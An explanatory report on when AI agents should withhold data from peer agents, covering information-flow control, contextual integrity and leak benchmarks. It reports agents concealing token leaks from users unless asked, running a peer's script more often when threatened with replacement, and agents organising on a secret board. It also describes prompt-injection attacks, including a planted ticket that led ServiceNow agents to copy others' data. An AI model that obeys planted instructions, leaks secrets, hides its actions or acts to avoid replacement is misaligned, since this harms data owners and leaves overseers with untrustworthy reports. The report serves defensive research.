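# When AI agents should withhold data from other agents: information-flow control in multi-agent systems

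## What does it mean for one AI agent to withhold data from another?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by exchanging messages and using tools such as databases, calendars or payment services. Companies increasingly run several agents together. One might plan a project while another keeps personnel files and a third pays invoices. An agent's peers are the agents it exchanges messages with, whether or not they have the same owner. Some of the data an agent holds should not reach every peer. An agent withholds data from a peer when it doesn't pass that data on, whether it refuses openly, gives a reduced answer or stays silent. Most methods for deciding what a peer may receive draw on information-flow control, a branch of computer security that sets rules on where data, and anything derived from it, may go once a program has read it.

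Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it its task. "Principal" also covers the owner of a piece of data, such as the patient described in a medical record. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through direct messages or by changing a shared environment. It adds that security in such systems does not compose, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. For example, an agent that reads payroll files and an agent that writes the company newsletter are each harmless alone, but connecting them could put payroll data in the newsletter.

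When ordinary programs exchange data, a programmer has decided in advance which fields go into each message. A language-model agent writes each message from scratch in free text, and what it includes depends on tendencies learned in training.

In many systems, a coordinating agent splits a job into parts and hands them to worker agents. Messages are only one of the ways data can travel between them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for such systems, counts seven channels: the final output to the user, messages between agents, the arguments an agent passes to a tool, the data a tool returns, shared memory that several agents can read, logs, and the files the system leaves behind. In one audited healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent gave the user an appointment confirmation that contained nothing sensitive, but sent the patient's complete medical record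 to a verification agent. Checking only the confirmation would have missed this. Common software frameworks did little to prevent such sharing. In MetaGPT, a framework for teams of programming agents, every agent could see every other agent's messages, and in AutoGPT any step of a task could read anything in memory.

### The wage request

Suppose a personnel agent holds the monthly pay of a team of five: Ana earns 8,500, Ben 6,000, Chloe 8,000, Dev 6,500 and Eva 12,000, for a total of 41,000. A project-manager agent in the same company is drawing up a budget, which requires the team's wage cost for the next quarter but no names. That cost is three times 41,000, or 123,000.

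The easiest reply is to send the whole pay table. The project-manager agent can add up the column itself and the budget will be correct, so people may not notice that anything went wrong. *ArguShield* (2026) documents the same pattern in tool calls. Agents picked sensible tools and did what the user asked, but also copied optional profile, insurance or medical-note details into the call.

The personnel agent should send the minimum necessary information, which is the least data that lets the peer complete its legitimate task. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for communication between agents, defines this in a testable way. A disclosure is sufficient if the receiver can complete its declared operation with that disclosure and whatever is already public. It is minimum-necessary if it is sufficient and no lower-risk disclosure on the list of candidates is also sufficient.

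Suppose the list for the wage request has four candidates. The full table is sufficient but carries the most risk. The five amounts without names are also sufficient, but 12,000 stands out, and anyone who knows that Eva leads the team can put her name back. (Xu and colleagues make the same point about diaries, where the pattern of someone's unavailable hours may still reveal the reason after the word "medical" is deleted.) A bare "yes, it fits the budget" would expose the least, but it is not sufficient because a budget line needs a number. The total of 123,000 is the best choice because it is sufficient and exposes nobody's pay.

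The minimum disclosure depends on the task. If the project-manager agent only had to check that wages stay under 130,000, "yes" would be enough and the total would reveal too much. The minimum also depends on which possible disclosures the system's designers list. If they had forgotten to include the total, the five bare amounts would have counted as the minimum. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that a model can find the best possible disclosure in unrestricted language. Even the minimum can be harmful, because anyone who knows that the team has five members can work out from the total that average monthly pay is 8,200.

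A company has reasons to limit what its own agents share with each other. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish keeping outsiders out from limiting what trusted insiders share, and privacy lawyers call the second data minimisation. They point to the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and to Article 25 of the European GDPR. Every extra copy of the pay table is also one more place where a later intruder can find it. And more detail does not always help the agent that receives it. In the simulated markets of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), fuller disclosure raised the gains from trade for some models and lowered them for others.

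### Who may read, and where the data may go next

The usual way to protect a payroll file is access control, which determines who may read it. It lets the personnel agent, but not the project-manager agent, open the file. Even when this rule is enforced perfectly, the pay table can still leak, because the personnel agent can read the file with permission and then put the contents in a message.

Computer scientists described this gap long before language models. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access checks restrict the release of information but not its propagation, so a program that has read the data may pass it on "through error or malice". Access could be limited to programs that will never misuse the data, but access control can't identify them. Myers and Liskov (1997) note in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* that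 the trust required is also transitive, meaning that the data's owner has to trust the first recipient and every program the data might reach from there. That is manageable in a small system but unworkable in a network where the project-manager agent talks to a budgeting service, which in turn talks to a contractor's agent.

Information-flow control therefore attaches the restriction to the data. A label on the pay table records who may receive it. In the simplest scheme, the label is either "secret" or "public". Taint tracking automatically applies the label to everything a program computes from the table. The sentence "Eva earns twice as much as Ben" should inherit the label because it comes from the table, even though it contains none of the table's figures. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, checks every message or tool call and can block any that has the wrong label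 for its destination.

Without exceptions, this rule would block the right answer too. The total of 123,000 changes whenever anyone's pay changes, so it also derives from secret data. Useful systems need declassification, the deliberate, authorised release of restricted data, or of something derived from it, to a wider audience. Myers and Liskov give the example of a bank that wants to keep its total assets up to date without giving the rest of its software free use of customers' transactions. A small component, the "totaller", has authority from both the customer and the bank, and may add the amount of a transaction to the total. Similarly, in the wage request, somebody with authority over the payroll has to decide that the team's sum may go to the project-manager agent, even though the entries may not.

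That decision covers only one step. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that reads records, sends them to an outside service for processing, shares a draft with a reviewing agent and delivers a report. Each step crosses a boundary and needs its own authorisation, and permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it. Authentication establishes that the request comes from the project-manager agent, but it does not determine what data that agent should receive.

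All of this concerns confidentiality, which means keeping data from reaching the wrong destinations. Integrity is the reverse, which means keeping data from the wrong sources out of a computation. Sabelfeld and Myers credit this symmetry to the security researcher Biba, but note that it is incomplete because a system can also damage integrity on its own, by calculating incorrectly. If the personnel agent mistakenly reports 132,000, the budget is wrong even though no secret has leaked.

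Confidentiality and integrity are hard to separate for AI agents because of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in data that an agent reads and the agent follows it as instructions. Suppose a supplier's offer in the project folder contains a line telling the reader to obtain the team's pay by name "for the audit". The project-manager agent reads the offer and sends the request. This is an integrity failure, because text from an untrusted source steered the agent, but it harms confidentiality. For this reason, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives data two labels, one for secrecy and one for how far to trust its source.

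### Four kinds of peer

The personnel agent sees only a request, and the words can be the same whatever lies behind them.

An honest but over-curious peer does its job and breaks no rules, but uses all the information it can reach. Xu and colleagues design their protocol to guard against roughly this kind of observer, which can inspect stored traces or ask further questions through an authorised route. If the project-manager agent were over-curious, it would look through the shared logs and then ask for the wage cost of one part of the team after another.

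A careless peer leaks data by accident. It receives the salary table and pastes it into a status report, which the contractor's agent reads. *AgentLeak* puts such leaks at its lowest threat level, where there is no adversary and the leaks come from bad configuration, the software framework's defaults, or overly helpful models.

A compromised peer is an agent that an outsider steers, often without its owner's knowledge. At the next level up in *AgentLeak*, the attacker does this without breaking into anything, just by planting content in web pages, documents or tool responses that agents will later retrieve. The peer's credentials remain genuine, so it will pass an identity check.

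A hostile peer works against the data's owner from the start because its own principal wants it to. For example, a recruiter's agent might pose as a planning partner. El Yagoubi and colleagues sort attackers by capability, so their top level includes both malicious insiders and outsiders who have seized a tool or an agent's role. For a decision about withholding, whose purpose the peer serves matters more than its capability. The owner of a compromised peer is a victim and will probably want a warning, while the owner of a hostile peer wrote the instructions it is following.

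Replying with only the team's total pay, 123,000, works fairly well against all four kinds of peer. A careless peer cannot leak Eva's pay if it never received it, and planted instructions cannot extract it from the project-manager agent's memory. The personnel agent does not even have to work out which kind of peer it faces, which is the best argument for sending the minimum necessary information by default. But while one total is safe with an over-curious peer, a series of totals for different groups may not be. A hostile peer, such as a competitor preparing a rival bid, may want the total itself, in which case the personnel agent should send nothing.

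### Contextual integrity

Someone still has to decide which flows are proper, and sorting data into "sensitive" and "not sensitive" is too crude a test for that. Researchers on agent privacy most often turn to a theory from Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. Her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) addressed surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy handled poorly. She proposed that information should be gathered and passed on in ways that suit the setting and follow its norms of distribution. Her later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes a flow by five parameters, all of which must be specified before anyone can judge the flow.

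| Parameter | The wage request | A change that could make the flow improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The personnel agent | A colleague's assistant that came across the file |
| Recipient | The project-manager agent | A supplier's agent |
| Subject | The team as a group | Eva alone |
| Type of information | Wage cost for a quarter | Monthly pay |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence | Free to pass on |

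Nissenbaum observes that people do not ask their coworkers what they earn. Yet the American tax authority requires people to report their pay, and few would call that a breach of privacy. The subject and the type of information are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms of sharing differ. A tag that records only how secret a payroll file is would not capture either difference.

The list may need a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, who worked with her on a formal version of the theory, has pressed for this addition and that she is increasingly persuaded. The wage case supports adding it, because the same agent, given the same total in confidence, could use it to draw up a budget or to decide which team to close. In *MNC*, the contract that accompanies each disclosure names a purpose, along with the recipient, the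 permitted fields, an expiry time, where the data may go next and whether an agent may store it in memory.

A harder problem is that the theory depends on settled norms, and hardly any exist yet for what a personnel agent may tell a project-manager agent. Nissenbaum concedes that many new practices have no useful precedent. For these, she proposes weighing the interests of those affected, then ethical and political values, then the purposes of the setting. People drafting a policy should do this weighing, because it would be hard for an agent to do while preparing a budget.

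Contextual integrity also differs more from minimum necessary information than the literature on agents tends to suggest. Nissenbaum expressly declines to equate privacy with secrecy or data minimisation. She judges a flow by whether it is appropriate, however much information it carries. El Yagoubi and colleagues take their definition of privacy from her theory, but they measure minimisation. Each test scenario in their benchmark has a vault of protected fields and an allowed set of fields that the task requires. Any other field from the vault that appears in a channel, even reworded, counts as a leak. If project managers in this company have always been entitled to see their team's pay, the full table might be an appropriate reply to the project-manager agent by Nissenbaum's standard, but the benchmark would still count five names and five salaries as leaked.

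## How often do AI agents give peers data they were told to keep?

The simplest way to protect the pay table is to add a line to the personnel agent's instructions, such as "never disclose individual salaries". Nothing outside the model enforces that line, so it works only if the model keeps following it while also trying to help the agent that is asking. Researchers have reported failure rates from under 1% to over 80%. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from how hard the peers pressed for the data and what the researchers counted as a leak.

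### A secret token in exchange for help

AE Studio, an American company, ran the most recent of these experiments as an internal hackathon, which news outlets reported in November 2026. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes the set-up. Nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. They held a secret token, which works like a password, and were explicitly told not to share it. They could also visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to get it, a coding agent first had to hand over its token and run a setup script. AE Studio took the idea from the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's test agents organised themselves on a secret message board, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts.

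The agents leaked the token in 15% of 181 trials with this "swarm" and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. The press reports describe that forum only as a normal help forum, so it is unclear whether it also requested the token. If it did, the difference shows the effect of pressure from 24 peers. If it didn't, the 2% shows only that agents rarely reveal a token without being asked.

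The models differed widely. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every request in all 50 of its trials, although a model with a true leak rate of 2% would also do so more than a third of the time. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two cheaper models. Both are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of price from that of openness or of the developer's training, though TechRadar presents the result as a matter of price. Two of the nine models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, have no complete score because the providers' content filters cut short their trials, according to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*.

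The press reports also mention 43 token handovers and 117 script runs. These counts are too high for the 181 trials, where rates of 15% and 24% would mean about 27 handovers and 43 script runs. The larger counts most likely include runs from other versions of the experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol had 50 trials, which also suggests this, since an even split of 181 trials among nine models would give each about 20. One other version had 49 runs, but it added only three handovers and five script runs. No outlet gives the total number of runs, so nobody can calculate a leak rate from the 43 handovers.

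Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 agents that gave away the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. A company that waits for its agents to report leaks would therefore miss most of them, while routinely asking agents at the end of each task would have revealed every token leak here and most of the script leaks.

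When AE Studio told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. The reports give no matching figures for posting the token. In the version with 49 runs, the instructions did not mention the forum, and agents had only "leftover notes" to lead them there, according to a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026). Even so, 80% opened the forum and 59% signed up, but only three (about 6%) posted the token.

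### Leaks without an attacker

Most agents in a company will negotiate budgets and schedules with peers working toward the same goal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 158 tasks for groups of two to four agents. In one task, three research teams divide 200 graphics processors. Each team's agent has public information, such as the minimum number of processors the team needs, and private information, such as how far the team could extend its deadline. The private information affects the outcome, so an agent can't simply ignore it. In an example from the paper, the agent allocating the processors asked a routine question, and a team leader's agent revealed that the team could manage with fewer processors if people worked overtime.

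The researchers first asked each model to sort its information into shareable and private. The models marked 25% to 44% of the private items as shareable, while people made this error about 10% of the time. Next, they asked the agent one direct question about a private value. The agent's instructions either identified the private items or said only that some information might be private. Finally, they put agents in a group chat of up to ten rounds, with instructions that identified the private items and the penalties for revealing them.

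| Share of cases with a leak | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, private items identified | 5.7% | 21.6% | 31.4% | 82.5% |
| Direct question, general warning only | 54.3% | 66.2% | 39.7% | 87.0% |
| Group chat, "passive" | 16.0% | 27.4% | 22.7% | 28.8% |
| Group chat, "active" | 59.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o failed in two ways. When asked one direct question after only a general warning, it leaked in 54.3% of cases. Identifying the private items cut this to 5.7%, so its main problem there was recognising what was private. In the active group chat, it was told exactly which items were private and still leaked in 59.9% of cases. The 5.7% result alone would have made it look almost safe. The comparison is rough, because ten rounds of conversation give an agent many more chances to leak than one question does.

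In passive chats, agents shared public information without asking about each other's data, while in active chats they questioned each other. Juneja and colleagues call both settings non-adversarial, but the active instructions told agents to "be smart" in their questions and promised five extra points for extracting a peer's numbers, which is close to how an over-curious peer behaves. The passive rates are a better guide to what happens when peers aren't looking for secrets, and even these range from 16% to 29%.

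A second *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) followed in October 2025, with newer models and 200 negotiations among three to seven agents. Agents could write to one peer or to the whole group, make proposals, and keep notes between rounds. The new version also recorded hints. After each negotiation, GPT-5 read the transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each private item fully, partly or not at all. In one scenario, an official secretly supports a project because he expects a donation. If his agent said that the project's success would help his finances and career, that would count as a partial leak.

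When explicitly told to keep the private items secret, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of them, Claude Opus 4.1 31.6%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.7% and GPT-4 56.0%. Most of these leaks were hints, and the models fully disclosed only 5% to 10.5% of all private items. Without instructions about what was private, they leaked between 4 and 10 percentage points more. (The abstract gives 35.1% for GPT-5 "even when explicitly stated not to", but the results table lists that figure for the condition without such instructions.) Telling an agent what to keep private therefore helped much less in these long negotiations than it had helped GPT-4o with a single question.

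In both versions, groups that leaked more also tended to get more done. In the June version, only 10.8% of tasks with at most 10% leakage ended in agreement, compared with 51% across the benchmark, and 6.3% met their success criteria, compared with about 30%. The paper calls this a "strong negative correlation", but the correlation is positive, since leakage and agreement rose together. In the October version, task completion scores also rose with leakage. GPT-4 leaked the most and reached agreement most often, though in only 9.2% of negotiations under explicit instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached agreement.

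This doesn't prove that leaking causes agreement. An agent that hardly takes part will reveal little and reach few agreements, and the October researchers suspect that Llama 4 Maverick behaved this way. More leaking also doesn't always go with better results, since GPT-5 leaked the least and generally had the highest scores for completing tasks. The October scenarios are solvable if the agents know each other's private information, but the benchmark doesn't guarantee a solution for agents that keep all of it secret, so some of the leaks may have been the only way to finish the task.

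### Leakage over a conversation

A peer that doesn't get the pay figures from the first message can ask again. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied how leakage builds up when two agents talk. They invented ten people, each with about 147 facts on topics such as health, money and housing. One agent represents a person and contacts another agent that plays, for example, a landlord or a psychiatrist. Running 49 tasks with every pairing of two different people gives 4,410 dialogues. GPT-5 applied contextual integrity to judge which facts were inappropriate to share in each task.

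With no privacy instruction, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed about 1.6% of the inappropriate facts in a one-turn exchange and 4.9% over six turns. The paper's claim that leakage rises up to threefold comes from this result. (Its table prints these rates ten times too high, but the text and the other averages agree on the lower values.) With an instruction to respect privacy, the same model's rate rose from 1.9% to 2.8%. The other two models' rates changed little between one turn and six. Qwen3-8B stayed at about 2%, and Llama 3.1 8B remained below 1%. A longer conversation can therefore increase leakage a lot, but there is little evidence that it usually does.

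The timing of leaks is better established. In six-turn dialogues, the leak rate per turn peaked in the first or second turn for almost every model and then fell. In the October *MAGPIE*, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had often given away much of their private information by the second or third round. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, also found that with an attacker present, leakage came mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Cutting conversations short would therefore prevent less than it might seem, because if the personnel agent is going to send the pay table, it will probably do so in its first reply.

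Sharma and colleagues also report that the privacy instruction reduced leakage by about 61% on average, but the effect varied by model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by two percentage points, while the Llama models and the Qwen3-8B variants improved by at most 0.2 points. Telling agents to complete the task as fully as possible raised leakage by 39% on average. Many companies would write that sort of instruction without considering its effect on privacy.

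Models that shared more of the facts a task required also leaked more of the inappropriate ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct shared 40% of the necessary facts and 3.6% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 26% and 0.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers conclude that capability and leakage go together as a "structural feature" of current systems, but seven open-weight models from two families are limited evidence for such a strong claim. The largest Qwen model leaked less than either of the two smallest, so how much a model says may explain the pattern better than its capability.

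### Shared agents and shared memory

In these studies, each agent keeps its own data and leaks it by talking. Inside a company, several employees may use the same agents and the same stored memory, so data can reach the wrong person in more ways. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 265 workplace scenarios. Each fact is labelled with whether the task needs it and which users may see it. If a meeting organiser needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, the agents should pass on the time but not the medical appointment behind it. Unlike in *MAGPIE*, every task can be solved correctly without using inappropriate information, so the agents never have to choose between privacy and success.

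The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent sees everyone's data. In the second, each user has an agent, and all messages go through a coordinator. In the third, the users' agents contact each other directly. All agents had a strong privacy instruction. The table gives averages over eight models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used or passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user | Necessary facts gathered | Tasks done correctly |
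|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 37% | 100% (by definition) | 96% | 72% |
| Coordinator | 26% | 15% | 70% | 49% |
| Direct contact | 19% | 16% | 57% | 53% |

Splitting up the data reduced violations, but largely because the agents shared less of everything instead of withholding only the inappropriate facts. Compared with a single agent, agents in direct contact shared about 50% fewer inappropriate facts and about 40% fewer necessary ones.

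Adding memory reduced leaks in messages but increased leaks overall. Gupta and colleagues gave the directly connected agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, private notes and a shared store that every agent could read. Under the strong privacy instruction, inappropriate facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, and the agents gathered more of what they needed. But they sent fewer messages because they now read the information from memory. When memory was counted too, restricted facts reached the wrong users 36% to 50% of the time, depending on the instruction, compared with 15% to 28% without memory. Anyone who monitored only the messages would miss this increase and record an improvement. In the wage example, the personnel agent might stop mailing the pay table but save it in the shared store, where the project-manager agent would find it.

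The agents were good at withholding facts unrelated to the task. In the single-agent arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol used 0.2% of purely personal facts, compared with 36% of private details attached to a necessary fact, like the medical appointment, and 43% of facts that only seemed relevant to the decision. If this holds for the wage request, Eva's home address is fairly safe because a budget doesn't need it, but her pay is at much greater risk because it is part of the total that the project-manager agent asked for.

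The network's shape also affects how much leaks when one of the agents is hostile. Liu and colleagues planted private information in one agent's memory and let a group of agents talk for ten rounds while an attacker among them tried to extract it. More information leaked when the agents had more connections, when the path between attacker and target was shorter, and when the target was more central. For example, if five agents in a company can all message each other, a contractor's compromised agent can question the personnel agent directly. If the five form a chain with these two at opposite ends, any request has to pass through three other agents. Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks, as much distance as possible between likely attackers and sensitive data, and limits on hubs and shortcuts.

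*PiSAs* partly supports the warning about hubs. For all eight models, fewer inappropriate facts appeared when agents contacted each other directly than when they went through a coordinator. But about the same number of restricted facts reached the wrong users in both arrangements. These agents could also contact any peer, so removing a hub does not replace limits on which agents may communicate.

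### Why the rates are hard to compare

A leak rate from one study can't be set beside a rate from another without checking what each one counts.

| Study | What the peers do | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| AE Studio | Demand the token as the price of help | The agent posts the token |
| Juneja and colleagues, June 2025 | Work together; in active chats, also earn points for extracting data | The exact private value appears in the chat |
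| Juneja and colleagues, October 2025 | Negotiate, with no attacker | GPT-5 can infer the private item, fully or partly |
| Sharma and colleagues | Hold an ordinary conversation | The agent states every part of an inappropriate fact |
| Gupta and colleagues | Cooperate on a task | An inappropriate fact surfaces, or any fact reaches a user who may not see it |
| Liu and colleagues | One attacks and the others talk | The attacker's final output contains the value or lets a model infer it |

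If an agent that should keep Eva's pay of 12,000 secret writes "Eva earns twice as much as Ben", the June *MAGPIE* would record no leak because the figure doesn't appear. *Loose Lips* would probably record none either, because it ignores facts that a message only implies. The October *MAGPIE* would probably record a partial leak, or a full one if Ben's pay had come up earlier. Agents therefore look safer when a leak has to match the secret's wording more closely. The October *MAGPIE* and *Topology Matters* also count what a model can infer, so their rates can include secrets pieced together from several messages.

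The unit of counting matters as much. Suppose an agent has an independent 5% chance of leaking each of the five salaries every time it handles a request. The leak rate is 5% if a study counts items, but 23% if it counts runs with at least one leak (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Gupta and colleagues run each scenario three times and count an item as leaked if it escapes in any run, which would give 14% for this agent. A low percentage can also mean several leaks per conversation. If 100 of a person's 147 facts are inappropriate for a task, the 4.9% in *Loose Lips* means about five disclosures in one conversation.

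Peers are hostile in AE Studio's experiment and *Topology Matters*, and cooperative in the passive chats, the October *MAGPIE*, *Loose Lips* and *PiSAs*. AE Studio's 15% leak rate is lower than many of the rates with cooperative peers, even though its agents were under attack. One reason may be that a token is so obviously secret. Liu and colleagues found that information about people's locations leaked more readily than credentials or official identifiers. A test with a password may therefore understate the risk to everyday business data, such as a team's cost.

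Several of the highest rates come from models that have since been replaced. The June *MAGPIE* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open-weight models of similar age, so its rates of 50% to 60% should not be used as estimates for current systems. The October version is also out of date, and its worst performer, GPT-4, dates from 2023. *Loose Lips* appeared in October 2026 but tested only Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The findings on network shape may stay valid longer, because Liu and colleagues saw the same broad trends when they changed the model.

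AE Studio and *PiSAs* both used models from 2026. In AE Studio's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol refused every open demand for a secret. In *PiSAs*, where nobody demanded anything, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result with direct contact but still used or passed on 9.2% of the inappropriate facts. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in that study, leaked something or missed a necessary fact in about 80% of its runs with direct contact, the lowest failure rate of any model in any arrangement. Recent models may have learned to recognise a request for a password as suspicious, but a colleague's reasonable question about a budget doesn't look suspicious.

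## How can an agent tell that a peer should not be trusted?

Since the wording of a request doesn't reveal what kind of peer sent it, the personnel agent needs other evidence. It can check who sent the request and on whose authority, what software the sender runs, how the sender has behaved before, and whether the stated task needs the data.

### Identity and delegated authority

Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is the main standard for how agents built by different companies find and contact each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. The card sits at a standard public web address, according to Zuplo's *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went* (2026), and since July 2025 publishers have been able to sign their cards.

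A valid signature proves that the holder of a cryptographic key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the description is true, so a recruiter could publish a correctly signed card for a "budget planning agent". The signature helps only if the personnel agent already knows whose key it is. Even then, the peer has to show that it is the agent on the card, for example by presenting a credential that only that agent holds.

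An agent has delegated authority when someone with the right to grant access has passed part of that right to it. The usual proof is an access token, a digital pass that might let the project-manager agent request one team's cost totals until Friday. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing these tokens. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects agents to tools and data sources, makes OAuth 2.1 mandatory, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026).

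A token proves that somebody granted an agent its rights, but not that this person wants what the agent is requesting now. Whoever steers the agent can also use its token. *MCP Poses Security Risks* similarly notes that OAuth keeps unauthorised users out of MCP servers but doesn't stop malicious data from flowing between them. In *How protocols turn agentic AI into a game of telephone* (Higgins, 2025), Petros Efstathopoulos, head of research at the security organisation RSAC, compares agent protocols to a phone company, which nobody expects to correct what callers tell each other. "The protocol is there just to create the connection," he says.

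Identity checks still stop impostors. In early 2026, the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform many companies use for support tickets and other office work. An attacker could impersonate someone by knowing only their email address. ServiceNow fixed the flaw quickly, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*.

### Attestation of the peer's software

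A credential doesn't show which program is using it. Hardware attestation can. A security chip in the peer's computer calculates a fingerprint of the software that the computer loads, then signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The personnel agent compares this fingerprint with that of an approved version. If they match and the chip is sound, the peer's computer loaded the approved software and not a doctored copy. (The same hardware can also run joint computations on data that neither side wants to hand over.)

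This check does not detect prompt injection, which leaves the software unchanged. If the approved version of the project-manager agent reads a supplier's offer and follows an instruction planted in it, the agent's fingerprint does not change. The fingerprint may also cover only part of the system, because many agents send their text to a language model on another company's servers, and those servers would need their own attestation.

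Often nobody outside the publisher can verify the software. Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders could not check the code, and that Ox could identify a source owner for only 70%. These percentages probably describe servers that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, because the same list says that 82% were malicious from the first version observed.

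The personnel agent also can't tell from a peer's exact version how well it resists injection. The number of attacks the vendor has trained it against is a poor guide too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained the same small model on two collections of successful attacks, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for being easy to hijack. In the worst case, the version trained on 7,132 attacks failed on 19 tasks, while the version trained on 4,282 failed on 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words.

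### The confused deputy

Even a genuine peer with a valid token and approved software may be carrying out an outsider's wishes. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early case. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which he had no permission to write to. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the records.

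The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and nothing indicated which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that carry permission to use the file. The user could then have passed the compiler only files he was allowed to write to.

The personnel agent is in the same position as the compiler. If it uses its own access to the payroll file to answer every question, the project-manager agent can read the file through the personnel agent.

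The Hacker News (2025) reported in November 2025 that Aaron Costello of AppOmni had found the same pattern in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. Now Assist agents can recruit each other for steps they can't do alone. AppOmni explains that, by default, agents in the same chat channel form a team and work with the access rights of the person who started the task.

Costello created an account that could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He then filed a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent, which copied the contents of another person's ticket into Costello's. The access checks allowed this because the administrator was entitled to read both tickets. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other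 tests, Costello got agents to email data out of the system and to give administrator rights to an account.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default, AdExchanger reports. Costello wanted it off by default. No component had malfunctioned, but the design combined an administrator's access rights with instructions from whoever had written the ticket, which is the mistake Hardy described.

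Costello's tests show that the attack is possible, not that criminals have used it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but ServiceNow did not dispute his observations.

### Requests that pass through several agents

To avoid becoming a confused deputy, the personnel agent needs to know where a request started as well as who delivered it. That information is easily lost when one agent summarises a request or delegates part of it, because the new message may no longer show who made the request or why. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, that a chain of exchanges can be unsafe even when every exchange in it is valid.

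*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a May preprint by independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, defines one version of this problem, "protocol pivoting", as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits trust between protocols, and reaches capabilities available only through another. For example, an agent might pick up planted text from a tool it reaches through MCP, then pass it over A2A as an ordinary task to a peer that might have rejected the same text from an unknown source.

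In October 2026, Mohiuddin announced that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city had all fixed flaws he had reported. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that their MCP servers contacted web addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led, so anyone steering the agent could direct the server to internal systems. A public advisory confirms Google's flaw and rates its severity 8.0 out of 10, but the account of the JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes comes from Mohiuddin himself.

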